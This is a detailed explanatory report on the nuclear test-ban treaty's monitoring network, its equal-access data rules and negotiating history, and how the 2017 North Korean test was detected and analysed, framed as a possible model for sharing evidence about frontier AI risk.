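# Equal access to nuclear test monitoring data, and whether AI risk assessment could copy it

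## The test-ban treaty and its monitoring system

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT) of 1996 bans all nuclear explosions. To check that states comply, its members have built a worldwide network of more than 300 stations that record tremors in the ground, sound in the sea and air, and traces of radioactivity. The recordings go to an office in Vienna, which sends them to the member states with its own analysis. Each government, rather than the office, decides whether anybody has tested a bomb. A small country receives the same network data as the United States or Russia.

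### The ban and its legal status

A state that joins the treaty promises not to carry out a nuclear explosion of any size, whether for weapons or for civilian purposes, and not to help anyone else do so. The treaty opened for signature on 24 September 1996, and 71 states signed that day. States have tested on only 10 occasions since then, compared with more than 2,000 tests in the five decades before, according to a July 2026 fact sheet from the treaty's organisation in Vienna (CTBTO, 2026). North Korea is the only country to have tested this century.

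The treaty is not yet in force. An annex lists 44 states that took part in the negotiations and had nuclear power or research reactors at the time, and the treaty takes effect 180 days after all of them have ratified. Thirty-five have done so. China, Egypt, Iran, Israel and the United States have signed but not ratified, and the US Senate rejected ratification in 1999. Russia ratified but withdrew its ratification in November 2023. India, North Korea and Pakistan have not signed.

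The nine states show little sign of ratifying the treaty. *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (Lederer, 2026) reported that the United States and Russia threatened in late 2025 to resume testing, and that President Trump accused Russia and China of having already tested, which both countries deny.

Treaty membership is still growing slowly. Tonga became the 179th state to ratify, at a ceremony in New York on 7 July 2026, according to CTBTO's *Tonga Ratifies CTBT, Completing Treaty Universalisation in Pacific Region* (2026). The treaty now has 188 signatories.

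The monitoring system is already running because the treaty requires it to be ready on the day the treaty enters into force. The signatories set up a preparatory commission in November 1996 to build it, and the commission's secretariat started work in Vienna the following March. The operation is still officially provisional. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO) will exist only once the treaty is in force, but the commission already goes by that name. Its budget for 2025 was about $139 million, mostly from member states' dues, according to CTBTO's *Annual Report 2025* (2026).

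States Signatories are countries that have signed the treaty. They sit on the commission and receive the data now. States Parties are countries that the treaty will bind once it is in force. Because a country only has to sign to join the data exchange, the United States, Russia and China all take part, although none of them currently has a ratification in place.

The treaty lets a State Party request an on-site inspection of a suspicious place, but only after entry into force, which has not yet happened. Until then, a government that doubts another's word must rely on the network's data, its own intelligence, and diplomacy.

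### What the stations record

The test-ban treaty provides for an International Monitoring System (IMS) of 337 facilities in 89 countries: 321 stations and 16 laboratories that examine radioactive samples. CTBTO certifies a facility once it meets the technical requirements, and had certified 307 by the end of 2025, according to figures in its annual report.

| Facility | Planned | Certified, end of 2025 |
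|---|---|---|
| Primary seismic stations | 50 | 45 |
| Auxiliary seismic stations | 120 | 110 |
| Hydroacoustic stations | 11 | 11 |
| Infrasound stations | 60 | 54 |
| Radionuclide stations | 80 | 73 |
| Radionuclide laboratories | 16 | 14 |
| Total | 337 | 307 |

University of Alaska Fairbanks' *UAF installs final U.S. piece in nuclear treaty monitoring system* reports that an infrasound station at Palmer Station in Antarctica was certified on 5 October 2026. This brings the number of certified facilities to 308, assuming no other facility gained or lost certification during the year.

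Seismic stations record vibrations travelling through the ground. The monitoring system relies on them most, because a state that wanted to test in secret would almost certainly do it underground. The last test anywhere else was China's atmospheric test in 1980. Waves from an explosion or an earthquake reach different stations at different times, and analysts use those differences to work out where and when the event happened. The primary stations send data to Vienna continuously. The auxiliary stations send theirs on request, usually for more detail on an event that the primary stations have already detected. Host countries must pay for the upkeep of auxiliary stations, and the CTBTO concedes that this has been a serious difficulty for some developing countries.

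Hydroacoustic stations detect sound in the oceans. According to EARTH Magazine's *Beyond the bomb*, eleven are enough for the whole world because sound travels extremely well in water, especially in a layer about a kilometre down, where the system's underwater microphones are placed. A certified station does not always supply data. All eleven were certified at the end of 2025, but the northern half of the one at Diego Garcia, in the Indian Ocean, still needed a ship to repair its undersea cable. CTBTO's *HA08 North repaired* reports that the repair, in mid-2026, gave the system full hydroacoustic coverage for the first time.

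Infrasound stations measure pressure waves in the air that are too low for humans to hear. Nuclear explosions in the atmosphere produce these waves, as do volcanoes, earthquakes and the aurora. Each station has a group of sensors set some distance apart, and the order in which a wave reaches them shows the direction it came from. The new station in Antarctica has four sensor sites and runs on solar power and batteries.

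Radionuclide stations sample the air for radioactive particles, and about half of them are also due to measure radioactive noble gases, chiefly xenon. These gases help detect underground tests because rock can trap the particles from a buried explosion, while noble gases are chemically inert and may seep out through cracks. By the end of 2025, CTBTO had certified only 26 of the 40 planned noble gas systems.

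Seismic, hydroacoustic and infrasound recordings (together, the waveform data) can locate an event and help show whether it was natural, but they cannot reliably show whether an explosion was nuclear. That requires detecting radioactive material, which is the job of the radionuclide stations. CTBTO's *International Data Centre*, a web page on the Vienna office, explains why this is slow and uncertain. The wind may take days or weeks to carry particles or gas to a station. A detection does not show where the material came from, so analysts have to trace the air's path backwards with weather models. The atmosphere also always contains some radioactive xenon, and the amount varies enough to hide the trace of a test or be mistaken for one. A well-sealed underground explosion may leak too little for any station to detect. A government can therefore know within hours where an event happened but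 never get physical proof of what it was.

Institutions in the host states run most of the stations. The University of Alaska Fairbanks, for example, looks after 22 of them for the United States. A government suspected of a nuclear test may therefore host some of the instruments nearest to the site.

### The data centre in Vienna and the national data centres

The International Data Centre (IDC) is the CTBTO office that receives, processes, stores and distributes the recordings. The organisation's communications network carried about 36 gigabytes of data and reports a day in 2025, and the archive goes back roughly thirty years. Computers search the incoming recordings for signals and match those that seem to come from the same event, then human analysts correct the results. Signatories can have both the raw data and the IDC's products, which are the event lists and reports it makes from that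 data. Within hours of a suspected test, they receive its location, time, depth and magnitude.

A national data centre (NDC) is the institution a state names to receive monitoring data and analyse them for its government. Usually it is an existing body, such as an earthquake institute or a radiation monitoring agency, and some countries divide the job among several. A state without an NDC still has the right to the data, but no institution responsible for analysing them. The CTBTO provides a free software package called "NDC in a box" and trains staff, because a government that can only read the IDC's bulletins depends on someone else's interpretation of the evidence.

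### Magnitude, yield and the 500-tonne mark

Arguments about suspected tests involve two numbers, magnitude and yield. Magnitude measures the size of a seismic event from the ground motion that stations record, corrected for their distance from the event. The scale is logarithmic, so an increase of one unit means ground motion ten times as large. Yield is the energy an explosion releases, expressed as the amount of TNT that would release the same energy. One kiloton is a thousand tonnes of TNT, and the Hiroshima bomb had a yield of about 15 kilotons.

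Stations measure only the magnitude. The yield is an inference, and seismologists generally draw it from a formula of this form:

magnitude = a + b × log₁₀(yield in kilotons)

b is around 0.75, while a depends on the rock and is about 4.45 for an explosion packed tightly into hard, stable rock. One kiloton in such rock gives a magnitude of roughly 4.5, and 500 tonnes gives roughly 4.2. Because halving the yield changes the magnitude so little, estimates of yield from magnitude are prone to large errors. Other kinds of rock can lower the magnitude by about 0.4 for the same explosion, and an analyst who assumed hard rock would then put the yield at less than a third of its true value. Setting off the device in a large underground cavity, known as decoupling, weakens the signal much further.

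According to a CTBTO statement of 17 February 2026, the IMS can identify events consistent with a nuclear test with a yield of about 500 tonnes or more, around a thirtieth of the yield of the Hiroshima bomb (CTBTO, 2026). The stations also record much smaller events, but often can't provide enough information for anyone to say with confidence what caused them.

The treaty bans nuclear explosions of every size, but the network can reliably detect only the larger ones. The treaty provides for inspections and procedures for disputed claims to address this gap, but Robert Floyd, the organisation's executive secretary, pointed out in the same statement that nobody can use them until the treaty enters into force. Nine states are holding up its entry into force, including the United States, Russia and China, which are now accusing one another or facing accusations. In April 2026 the Kurdish outlet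 Rudaw quoted Floyd as saying that more work was needed to build confidence "that any test would be detected".

For larger explosions the record is good. The network detected all six of North Korea's declared tests.

### Who is outside the data exchange

States gain the right to the monitoring data by signing the treaty. The most important non-signatories are India, North Korea and Pakistan, because all three have nuclear weapons. The CTBTO lists for the end of 2025 also show Bhutan, Mauritius, Saudi Arabia, South Sudan and Syria as non-signatories. A state that has not signed still faces scrutiny, as North Korea's case shows, but it has no right to the data and must rely on its own sensors and whatever scientific data are public.

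A non-signatory that hosts IMS facilities, or is due to host them, can take the limited role of observer. According to *CTBTO Preparatory Commission*, a profile by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit group in Washington, observers may attend working group meetings that concern the IMS but have no part in decisions. Pakistan was an observer in 2018. Observer status is not the same as a signatory's right of full access to the data.

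Private citizens and researchers have no such right either. Scientists can apply for free access to particular data sets under contract. At the end of 2025, 28 of these contracts were active, with 60 users in 13 countries.

### The question for AI

Most governments learn how dangerous a frontier AI model (one of the most capable of its day) may be from the company that built it or from that company's home government. Their position is roughly that of a small state whose only information about a suspected nuclear test comes from the suspected country. Would equal access to the underlying evidence let these governments check the findings themselves?

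## The rule that every state gets the same data

The CTBTO cannot choose which member states see its monitoring data. The treaty sets out the duty to share in Article IV, on verification, and the related services in Part I of its Protocol (CTBTO, *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT)*, 2022). Both will bind only once the treaty is in force. Until then, signatories get the data through the provisional operation described in CTBTO's 2023 paper on the treaty's entry into force.

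### The duty to share

Paragraph 4 of Article IV gives all States Parties an equal right of verification, whatever their technical and financial means, and an equal obligation to accept it. Paragraph 9 requires the organisation to make the information it obtains through the verification system available to all of them. The exception is in paragraph 8, which protects confidential information about civil and military activities and facilities. This protection matters most for on-site inspections, because inspectors may see things unrelated to nuclear testing.

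Paragraph 14 lists the duties of the Technical Secretariat, which is the organisation's staff and includes the IDC. Under 14(e), the secretariat must make available all data, "both raw and processed", and any reports it produces. Under 14(f), it must give States Parties "equal, open, convenient and timely access to all stored data". It must also store everything, so a government can go back to old recordings if a dispute comes up years later.

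With the raw data, a state can check whether the IDC's analysts missed a signal or put an event in the wrong place. Under paragraph 14(k), the secretariat must also share, on request, the techniques it uses to process and analyse the data, so a state can redo the IDC's work and compare its results with the IDC's.

Paragraph 18 gives each State Party the right to take part in the data exchange and to have all the data that reach the IDC. The organisation pays for whatever a state selects from the standard range of reports and services, and the state pays only for extras.

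In return, each state is responsible for how it uses the data. It must keep confidential anything the organisation gives it in confidence, and may use that information only in connection with its rights and obligations under the treaty. Under paragraph 10, nothing in the treaty restricts the international exchange of data for scientific purposes.

A state could in principle lose its access. Under Article V, the Conference of the States Parties, in which every party has a vote, may suspend the rights and privileges of a state that fails to correct a compliance problem when asked. That wording seems broad enough to cover the data. A state that owes two full years' contributions loses its vote, but the treaty does not also remove its access to the data.

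### Who decides what an event was

Under paragraph 18 of Part I of the Protocol, the IDC processes the recordings and sends the resulting products to States Parties free of charge. The products are "without prejudice to final judgements with regard to the nature of any event", which remain the responsibility of States Parties.

The IDC must state how uncertain its estimates for each event are. It also screens events, applying standard tests to set aside those consistent with earthquakes or with non-nuclear human activity. For each event, it must give a numerical measure of how well the event meets the screening criteria. Governments keep control of these criteria because the Conference has to approve the initial set. Governments also decide whether an event left over after screening was a nuclear test.

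A state can ask the IDC for more than the standard products, and the Protocol has different rules for who owns and sees the results.

| Service | Whose product it is | Who gets the results |
|---|---|---|
| Standard event lists and bulletins | The IDC's | All States Parties |
| Expert analysis to help identify the source of an event | The requesting state's | All States Parties |
| Screening by a state's own criteria | The requesting state's | The requesting state |
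| Running a state's own software at the IDC | The requesting state's | No specific rule on sharing |

The IDC regularly and automatically applies each state's own screening criteria. A government worried about one region could, for example, have the IDC pick out every event there above a certain size. A state that distrusts the IDC's calculations, or wants a measurement that the IDC does not make, can supply its own software, and the IDC will install it.

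Expert analysis is the closest a state can get to a judgment from the IDC on what caused a specific event. IDC staff examine the network's data, and any other relevant data the state provides, to help the state identify the cause. The result counts as the state's own product, so the IDC takes no official position even though its staff did the work.

This help has a drawback for a small country. Because every State Party can see the result, the suspected country can find out which event somebody is worried about. A country with its own experts can study the same event privately and reveal its suspicions only when it is ready. The Protocol addresses this by requiring the IDC to help states develop the ability to receive and analyse data at their own NDC, though a country still has to find people to staff it.

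### Data exchange before the treaty

The Group of Scientific Experts, a body of government-appointed specialists in Geneva, started work on shared monitoring in 1976, almost two decades before the treaty negotiations began. Its task, as stated in its full name, was to consider international measures "to Detect and Identify Seismic Events". The group carried out three technical tests of possible seismic networks, according to *Unfinished Business* (Johnson, 2009), a history of the negotiations.

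The third test began full-scale operation in January 1995, while diplomats were still negotiating the treaty. The data went to a prototype IDC in Arlington, Virginia, which the United States had built with an international team. According to Bratt's *US Concept for a CTBT International Data Center*, 10 countries were taking part in February 1994, with 6 primary and 13 auxiliary stations. By August 1995, 38 countries were taking part, with 35 primary and 71 auxiliary stations, and the centre was receiving data around the clock. Its bulletin listed an average of about 60 events a day and came out roughly two days after the recordings.

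The trial also showed that participants with the same data could still know much more about some regions than others, because the network's coverage varied. It could be expected to detect events down to about magnitude 3.1 in northern Europe but only down to 4.7 in the southern oceans, a difference of about forty times in ground motion. Even for events within 2,000 kilometres of a station, locations were typically uncertain by 40 to 50 kilometres, though Bratt expected this to improve with more stations and better calibration.

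By the time the negotiators had to agree on the IDC's duties, the trial had given them a working example. The trial was in one way more open than the treaty, because anyone could read its seismic bulletins on the World Wide Web. It also put the United States in a strong position, because no other country had run such a centre.

### The dispute over the data centre's role

Governments negotiated the treaty between January 1994 and September 1996 at the Conference on Disarmament, a standing forum in Geneva. The Conference's *Report of the Ad Hoc Committee on a Nuclear Test Ban* (1995) records that the negotiators had instructions to take the scientific group's work into account. The delegations' papers it lists show how the disagreement over the IDC developed. The United States presented its approach to the centre on 2 December 1994. Ten days later Australia submitted *Preliminary Event Identification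 (PEI) and CTBT Verification* (1994), a progress report on its research into how a centre might make a first identification of events. In March 1995 Australia submitted a paper on building automated identification into the IDC's bulletins to make the information more accessible.

The United States wanted the IDC to stop at an earlier stage of the analysis. Bratt worked at the Advanced Research Projects Agency, the US defence research agency building the prototype. In the plan he described, the IDC would do most of the heavy computing, including measurements that help tell explosions from earthquakes, but governments would apply their own criteria to decide what an event was, who was responsible and how to respond. According to Johnson, the US delegation argued that anything beyond processing and distributing the data would usurp the states' responsibility to judge compliance.

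The main opposition came from the Group of 21, an alliance of non-aligned countries. They feared that most governments, which could not analyse so much data, would have no real part in decisions. They wanted reports that were easier to use, with some analysis and at least a preliminary identification of clearly natural events.

Few governments seem to have wanted the IDC to declare violations. Johnson reports that some members of the Group of 21 would have preferred the IDC to say explicitly if a violation had occurred. But most states thought that they should assess compliance themselves because it required political judgement, and there was no serious or lasting dispute over this view. The argument was mostly about how much analysis the IDC should do before governments took over.

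Disagreement over cost intensified the argument. In February 1996 Ralph Alewine, the US delegate coordinating the talks on the IDC, circulated three options and presented the one closest to the US position as the cheapest for the organisation. Other negotiators replied that it would be the most expensive for any country that wanted to take a full part in decisions, since each would have to pay for the missing analysis itself. Germany then became the first Western ally to oppose the United States publicly on the issue. It argued that the three options differed only in their degree of technical evaluation, and that substantial filtering by the IDC would save money in the long run and let more states participate.

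Jaap Ramaker, the Dutch ambassador who chaired the negotiations in 1996, based a compromise on Alewine's second option. Under it, the IDC would screen events by agreed international criteria, filter data by each state's own criteria on request, and provide some additional technical assistance. The United States and the others accepted this "enhanced option 2" in May 1996, and all three parts are in the Protocol.

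There was a good case for giving the IDC a bigger role. A government without seismologists cannot do much with raw recordings. If the IDC gives it no conclusion, it will probably have to rely on the conclusion of a larger power, which may be the accuser or the accused. A finding by international staff using published methods would be harder to dismiss as a rival's propaganda. It would also put pressure on governments that would rather say nothing about an awkward event.

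One argument for letting each state reach its own verdict is that seismic data alone cannot prove that an explosion was nuclear, and some governments have relevant intelligence that the IDC never sees. The National Research Council's *The Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (2012), a technical review for the United States, describes a division of labour in which the CTBTO detects and locates events and member states are responsible for identifying them.

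There is also a political argument for letting each state judge for itself. The organisation depends on its members to fund it and operate its stations. If its staff could find a member guilty, a powerful state would have a strong reason to pressure them or influence who was hired. An official finding of innocence could be just as harmful, because other governments would find it hard to disagree. When each state makes its own judgement, there is no single judge to influence, and any government that spots a mistake can use the shared data to show it.

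The political argument seems stronger, because a wrong verdict from Vienna would also damage trust in the data. But independent judgement protects against pressure and error only if enough governments can analyse the recordings. The compromise helps by removing many clearly natural events, but it leaves the difficult cases to governments with very unequal resources.

### Intelligence that states can keep to themselves

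The equal-access rule covers what the organisation collects, but not national technical means, such as a country's own satellites and sensors. Under paragraph 5 of Article IV, a state may use information from these sources if it was obtained in a way consistent with international law, including respect for other states' sovereignty. The treaty does not require the state to share that information. The United States has a great deal of such information, and the National Research Council notes that US capabilities of this kind are mostly classified.

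China and Pakistan objected strongly to this inequality during the negotiations. Acronym's *A Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty* (1997), a report by a British group that followed the talks, quotes Pakistan's foreign minister warning that such information could be "subjective, selective and unreliable". China's ambassador, Sha Zukang, argued that relying on it to trigger inspections would put most states in an extremely unequal position. China wanted the international network to include satellites, whose data all members would have shared, but most delegations thought this too expensive.

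The US argued that a cheat could study a known network, calculate the chance of detection and design a test to evade detection. Cheating would be riskier if the cheat didn't know what other governments might see. The US also had a domestic reason. Acronym reports hints from Washington that the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies would refuse to certify the treaty as verifiable if they could not use their own information, which would have hurt the treaty's chances in the Senate.

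Several countries sought a compromise. France proposed admitting intelligence but giving it different weight from the network's data, and South Africa wanted the new organisation to help evaluate the intelligence. The United States rejected these ideas and called the issue a "treaty breaker". Ramaker's final text allowed national technical means, with the condition about international law. Russia understood that condition to exclude espionage.

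Small states therefore have equal access to the shared monitoring data, but not to everything the great powers know. However, Acronym expected many governments to regard the shared data as more objective than intelligence, and so more persuasive in a request for an inspection.

### From suspicion to inspection

A government that suspects a test should, whenever possible, first try to clarify the matter. It can ask the suspected state directly, and that state must reply within 48 hours. It can ask the Director-General, who heads the secretariat, for any relevant information the staff have. Or it can go through the Executive Council, a body of 51 member states, which must forward the question to the suspected state within 24 hours. That state again has 48 hours to answer, and the council must inform all other States Parties of the question and the reply.

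If the answer is unsatisfactory, the state can request a council meeting. It can also request an on-site inspection at any point, without seeking clarification first. The inspection request may rely on the network's data, national technical means or both, and the treaty sets a tight schedule for handling it.

| Time limit after the request | Step |
|---|---|
| 2 hours | The Director-General acknowledges the request |
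| 6 hours | The Director-General passes it to the suspected state |
| 24 hours | The Director-General sends it to the council and all other States Parties |
| 96 hours | The council votes |
| 6 days | Inspectors arrive at the point of entry |

The schedule is short because some of the evidence disappears. During the negotiations, Chinese experts pointed out that radioactive xenon-133 would no longer be detectable after about two weeks.

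An inspection needs 30 votes in favour from the council's 51 members, so 22 members can block it by voting against, abstaining or staying away. The negotiators settled this number last. The United States wanted inspections to go ahead unless a majority of the council voted to stop them, because it feared delays would give a cheat time to destroy evidence. China, Russia, India, Pakistan, Israel and others worried about harassment and spying on military sites, and wanted to require a two-thirds or three-quarters majority for approval. Ramaker proposed a simple majority, but China said it could not sign on those terms. The United States accepted 30 votes in August 1996, weeks before the treaty opened for signature.

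An inspection can cover up to 1,000 square kilometres and last 60 days, and it can be extended by 70 more. The team may have up to 40 people, not counting extra staff during drilling, and none may come from the requesting or the inspected state. The inspected state may protect secrets unrelated to testing, but it may not use this right to hide a violation. Drilling requires a separate majority vote.

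The Director-General sends the inspection report to all States Parties, along with relevant network data and the views of the requesting and inspected states. The council then considers whether anyone has broken the treaty. Governments, not the technical staff, make this judgment, which is the closest the system comes to a collective verdict. The Conference can then recommend collective measures against a violator and take the matter to the United Nations. In urgent cases, the council can take it there itself. If the council decides that a request was frivolous or abusive, it can make the requesting state pay for the preparations and suspend its right to ask for inspections.

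A small state that has reached its own conclusion must therefore persuade many other governments before inspectors can visit the site. Shared data make this easier, because every council member can check the same recordings. But the council will not exist until the treaty enters into force, so for now an accused state has no treaty obligation to answer within 48 hours or to let anyone in.

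## How a recording becomes evidence that any state can examine

North Korea carried out its sixth and largest nuclear test at 03:30 universal time on 3 September 2017, under a mountain at its Punggye-ri test site. The country hosted no monitoring stations, but the shock travelled through the ground to stations worldwide. Over the following hours and days, the IDC gave signatories a series of increasingly careful analyses.

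The delays below come from CTBTO's undated guide *Waveform data processing and analysis* and from *CTBTO* (Coyne, Bobrov and colleagues, 2012), a chapter IDC staff wrote for a seismology manual.

| What member states receive | Who makes it | Usual delay |
|---|---|---|
| Recordings from primary stations | Stations | Under 5 minutes |
| Standard Event List 1 | Computers | 1 hour |
| Standard Event List 2 | Computers | 4 hours |
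| Standard Event List 3 | Computers | 6 hours |
| Reviewed Event Bulletin | Human analysts | Up to 10 days |
| Standard Screened Event Bulletin | Computers | Straight after the reviewed bulletin |
| Noble gas measurements | Stations | 48 hours |
| Radioactive particle measurements | Stations | 72 hours |

The ten-day target for the reviewed bulletin applies to the current provisional operation and will fall to 48 hours once the treaty is in force. In 2017 the analysts needed only two days.

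### Signing the data

A seismic station has a sensor, a recorder with an accurate clock and a link to Vienna, usually by satellite. Before the data leave the station, a tamper-resistant device uses a secret number, the private key, to compute a signature from each block of data. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature, and the check fails if somebody has changed a reading along the way. An NDC can run this check itself, so it does not have to rely on the IDC to confirm that the recordings are genuine.

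The signature protects the data only from the moment of signing, so it can't show that the sensor was recording undisturbed ground. Stations therefore also report whether the vault door is open, whether the clock is right and whether someone is running a calibration signal. States depend on the CTBTO to issue and manage the keys.

### Picking a signal out of the noise

The ground is always moving slightly, because of wind, waves and traffic. To find a signal, the IDC's computers compare the average strength of the recording over a short time with its average over a longer time:

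signal-to-noise ratio = short-term average ÷ long-term average

The short window is typically one second and the long one 60 seconds. If ground movement averaged 2 nanometres over the past minute and 15 nanometres over the last second, the ratio of the short average to the long one is 7.5. If the threshold for that station is 3.5, the computer records a detection.

The figures 7.5 and 3.5 come from Coyne and colleagues' description of a real detection at GERES, a station in Germany. The station is an array, a group of sensors spread over a few kilometres. The computer lines up the signal by shifting the sensors' recordings to allow for the time a wave takes to cross the array. It then adds the recordings together, which cancels out much of the noise. With 16 sensors, the ratio can improve by up to four times.

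The choice of filter matters too. The GERES signal stood out when the computer kept only vibrations of 1 to 3 cycles per second. At 2.4 to 4 cycles per second, the ratio was only 3.0, below the threshold of 4.0 for that filter, so an analyst who used only the higher band would have missed the signal.

For each detection, the computer measures the arrival time, strength, direction and apparent speed across the station. The speed helps identify the type of wave. At an array, anything slower than about 2.9 kilometres per second counts as noise.

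### Matching signals to an event

The computers then have to work out which signals from separate stations came from the same event. More than 100 earthquakes typically occur each day, so signals from different events often overlap.

The IDC gives each signal a weight and requires a minimum total to keep chance matches out of the lists. At a primary array, the first wave to arrive counts for 1.8: 1.0 for its time, 0.4 for its direction and 0.4 for its apparent speed. Two arrays give 3.6, just enough for the automatic lists, which require 3.55. The reviewed bulletin requires 4.6, so an event usually needs at least three primary stations. Signals at auxiliary stations help to fix the location but add nothing to the total. The bulletin therefore leaves out a small event that only one or two primary stations detected, even if several auxiliary stations recorded it clearly.

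To locate an event, the computer starts with a rough position and time and predicts when the waves should have reached each station. It then adjusts its guess to make this sum as small as possible:

sum over all measurements of [(observed − predicted) ÷ uncertainty]²

It stops when the next adjustment would move the event by less than half a kilometre and half a second.

In 2017 the first automatic result, from 36 seismic stations, gave a magnitude of 5.8 and placed the event in the area of the test site, but its depth was badly wrong. The automatic solution that CTBTO (2017) published that day has a depth of 32 kilometres and a start time of 03:30:06. The US Geological Survey's reviewed solution, in *M 6.3 Nuclear Explosion* (2017), has a depth of zero and a time of 03:30:01. Waves from a deeper source reach distant stations sooner, so a solution that is too deep must also have a start time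 that is too late. Nobody can set off a bomb 32 kilometres down, so a government that took the automatic depth literally would have concluded that this was an earthquake.

### What human analysts change

IDC analysts review every event in the third automatic list. They throw out events that never happened, separate signals that the computer wrongly combined, and search the recordings for events it missed. According to CTBTO, this cuts the number of events by about half. The analysts also add many events. The seismologist Ivan Kitov estimates in *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020* (2026) that only about 60% of the events in the reviewed bulletin started from the automatic list.

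The reviewed bulletin for the 2017 test came out on 5 September. CTBTO's *September 2017 DPRK Nuclear Test* (2017) reports detections at 41 primary and 90 auxiliary seismic stations, two hydroacoustic stations and one infrasound station. The magnitude estimate rose to 6.1. The location was now uncertain by about 6.7 kilometres, an area of 109 square kilometres, or roughly a ninth of the area an on-site inspection may cover.

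The computers had also detected a smaller event eight and a half minutes after the explosion. The IDC compared the shapes of the two signals and estimated that the smaller event happened at about the same spot and was two magnitude units lower. By 7 September, the IDC had concluded that it was not another explosion.

### Screening out earthquakes

After the analysts finish, computers apply the screening tests. A conference abstract on magnitude measurements, *mb Variations* (2021), defines screening as rejecting the hypothesis that an event was a single underground explosion. An event therefore stays on the list unless there is good evidence against an explosion.

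The most effective test compares two kinds of magnitude. Body-wave magnitude, mb, measures waves that travel through the Earth's interior. Surface-wave magnitude, Ms, measures slower waves that travel along its surface. For the same mb, an earthquake usually has a larger Ms than an explosion. The IDC originally used this dividing line:

Ms = 1.25 × mb − 2.2

If an event's Ms was above the line by more than the margin of error, the IDC screened the event out.

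North Korea's much smaller test of May 2009 shows how close the result can be. The IDC measured an mb of 4.5 and an Ms of 3.6. At that mb, the line is at 1.25 × 4.5 − 2.2, or about 3.4. The test was therefore on the earthquake side, and only the margin of error kept it from being screened out.

Seismologists have since proposed a more cautious line, Ms = mb − 0.64, which Selby and colleagues derived from 409 past underground explosions (Sianipar, Diansari and colleagues, 2015, *Discrimination of DPRK February 12th, 2013 Earthquake as Nuclear Test*). For the 2009 test, this line is at Ms 3.86, which puts the event on the explosion side. For an mb of 6.1, as in 2017, the old line is at Ms 5.43 and the new one at 5.46, so the choice of line would hardly matter. It matters most for small explosions, which a government might hope to hide.

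The physics behind the screening test is still not fully understood. *Towards a physical understanding of the mb:Ms Event Screening Criterion* (2015) points out that North Korea's first three nuclear tests all had a higher Ms than other explosions of similar mb.

The IDC also screens events by depth and, at sea, by the sound they make in the water. It compares the fast P waves with the slower S waves, because explosions tend to produce relatively strong P waves, but it does not use the result for screening. The member states' technical working group decided that using it would increase the risk of screening out a real explosion.

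Most events stay in the screened bulletin. Villagrán, Mialle and Graham, in *Statistical Comparison between the SSEB and the REB*, set out what to expect from the 34,000 to 39,000 events that the IDC reviews in a typical year:

| Result of screening | Share of reviewed events |
|---|---|
| Screened out | 32% |
| Too small to consider (mb below 3.5) | 35% |
| Not enough data for any test | 19% |
| Tested and not screened out | 14% |

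The last group alone contains around 5,000 events a year. Almost all of them must be earthquakes or industrial blasts, so a government that relies on the screened bulletin still has a lot of sorting to do.

### Radioactivity and wind

The seismic evidence in 2017 was consistent with a man-made explosion, but the IDC would not call it nuclear without radioactive traces. A particle station pumps at least 12,000 cubic metres of air through a filter each day. The sample then sits for up to a day before a detector measures its gamma rays for at least 20 hours. A noble gas station separates xenon from a much smaller volume of air and measures four of its radioactive forms. Their proportions can help distinguish an explosion from a reactor leak.

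The IDC used a weather model to predict where gas from Punggye-ri would go if it had started leaking immediately and kept leaking, so analysts knew which stations to watch and when. They had reason to be patient, because xenon from North Korea's 2013 test was detected about 55 days after the explosion. For this test, the CTBTO reported in April 2018 that it had detected no radioactivity it could link to the explosion or its aftershocks, and that there was now very little chance of doing so.

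In *A multi-technology analysis of the 2017 North Korean nuclear test*, a German team (Gaebler, Ceranna and colleagues, 2019) examined several detections of xenon-133 in the region. Wind modelling showed that the test site was an unlikely source of the September 2017 detections, but the team thought a delayed leak from the site was a possible source of the October detections at a monitoring station in Russia. The CTBTO and the German team seem to differ mainly over how strong a link has to be before it is worth reporting. A possible leak does not prove anything by itself, because reactors also release xenon-133.

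### What a national data centre can redo

Each government nominates the people who may use the CTBTO's online portal. According to the CTBTO's *Secure Web Portal*, these users get recordings, IDC products, software, documentation and figures on how well the system is performing. They can also have bulletins emailed to them. In 2025 there were 117 subscriptions to the reviewed bulletin but only 15 to the screened one.

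An NDC can start again from the recordings, choose its own filters, leave out a station it distrusts and add national stations outside the IMS. Karl Koch of Germany's Federal Institute for Geosciences and Natural Resources, which runs the German NDC, did this after the 2009 test. *Re-examination of Surface Wave Magnitude Estimates for the North Korean Event* describes how he downloaded the IMS recordings and measured the surface waves again with the German centre's own software.

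Koch broadly confirmed the IDC's measurements but found two problems. One of the 15 stations had no visible surface wave, so its reading was spurious. The IDC had also left out seven usable stations, nearly all of which gave above-average values. Correcting both problems raised the average Ms from 3.6 to 3.74, and Germany's national stations gave an average about 0.1 higher still. The better measurements moved the nuclear test further into the earthquake range, and Koch concluded that, with them, the IDC's rule at the time might well have screened it out. The revised IMS average would still fall on the explosion side of the newer line, 3.86.

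The bulletin was correct in 2009, but partly by luck. Someone had to re-examine the recordings to discover that the rule needed improvement.

For the 2017 test, Gaebler and colleagues, several of them from the same institute, tried to improve on the IDC's location. Adding 25 regional stations made little difference, because even the nearest was 372 kilometres away. Comparing North Korea's six tests worked much better. Explosions at almost the same place produce very similar recordings at a given station, and small differences in arrival time show how far apart they were. The comparison gave the tests' relative positions to within 100 metres. Satellite radar had already shown where the ground moved most after the January 2016 test, and the researchers used that point to place all six tests on the map.

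The German location for the 2017 test is about 4 kilometres from the IDC's, well within the uncertainty the IDC had given. The team also estimated the depth at around 600 metres, by modelling how waves reflected off the surface above the explosion. The automatic solution had given a depth of 32 kilometres.

### Where competent analysts differ

Analysts disagreed even about the size of the 2017 test. The IDC gave a magnitude of 6.1, the German team 6.2 and the US Geological Survey 6.3, partly because institutions define magnitude differently. The IDC measures the strongest movement in roughly the first five and a half seconds of the P wave, within a fixed range of frequencies. This method suits explosions, which are brief, but underestimates large earthquakes. It gave the 2004 Sumatra earthquake a body-wave magnitude of only 5.7, while the US earthquake centre's method gave 7.2.

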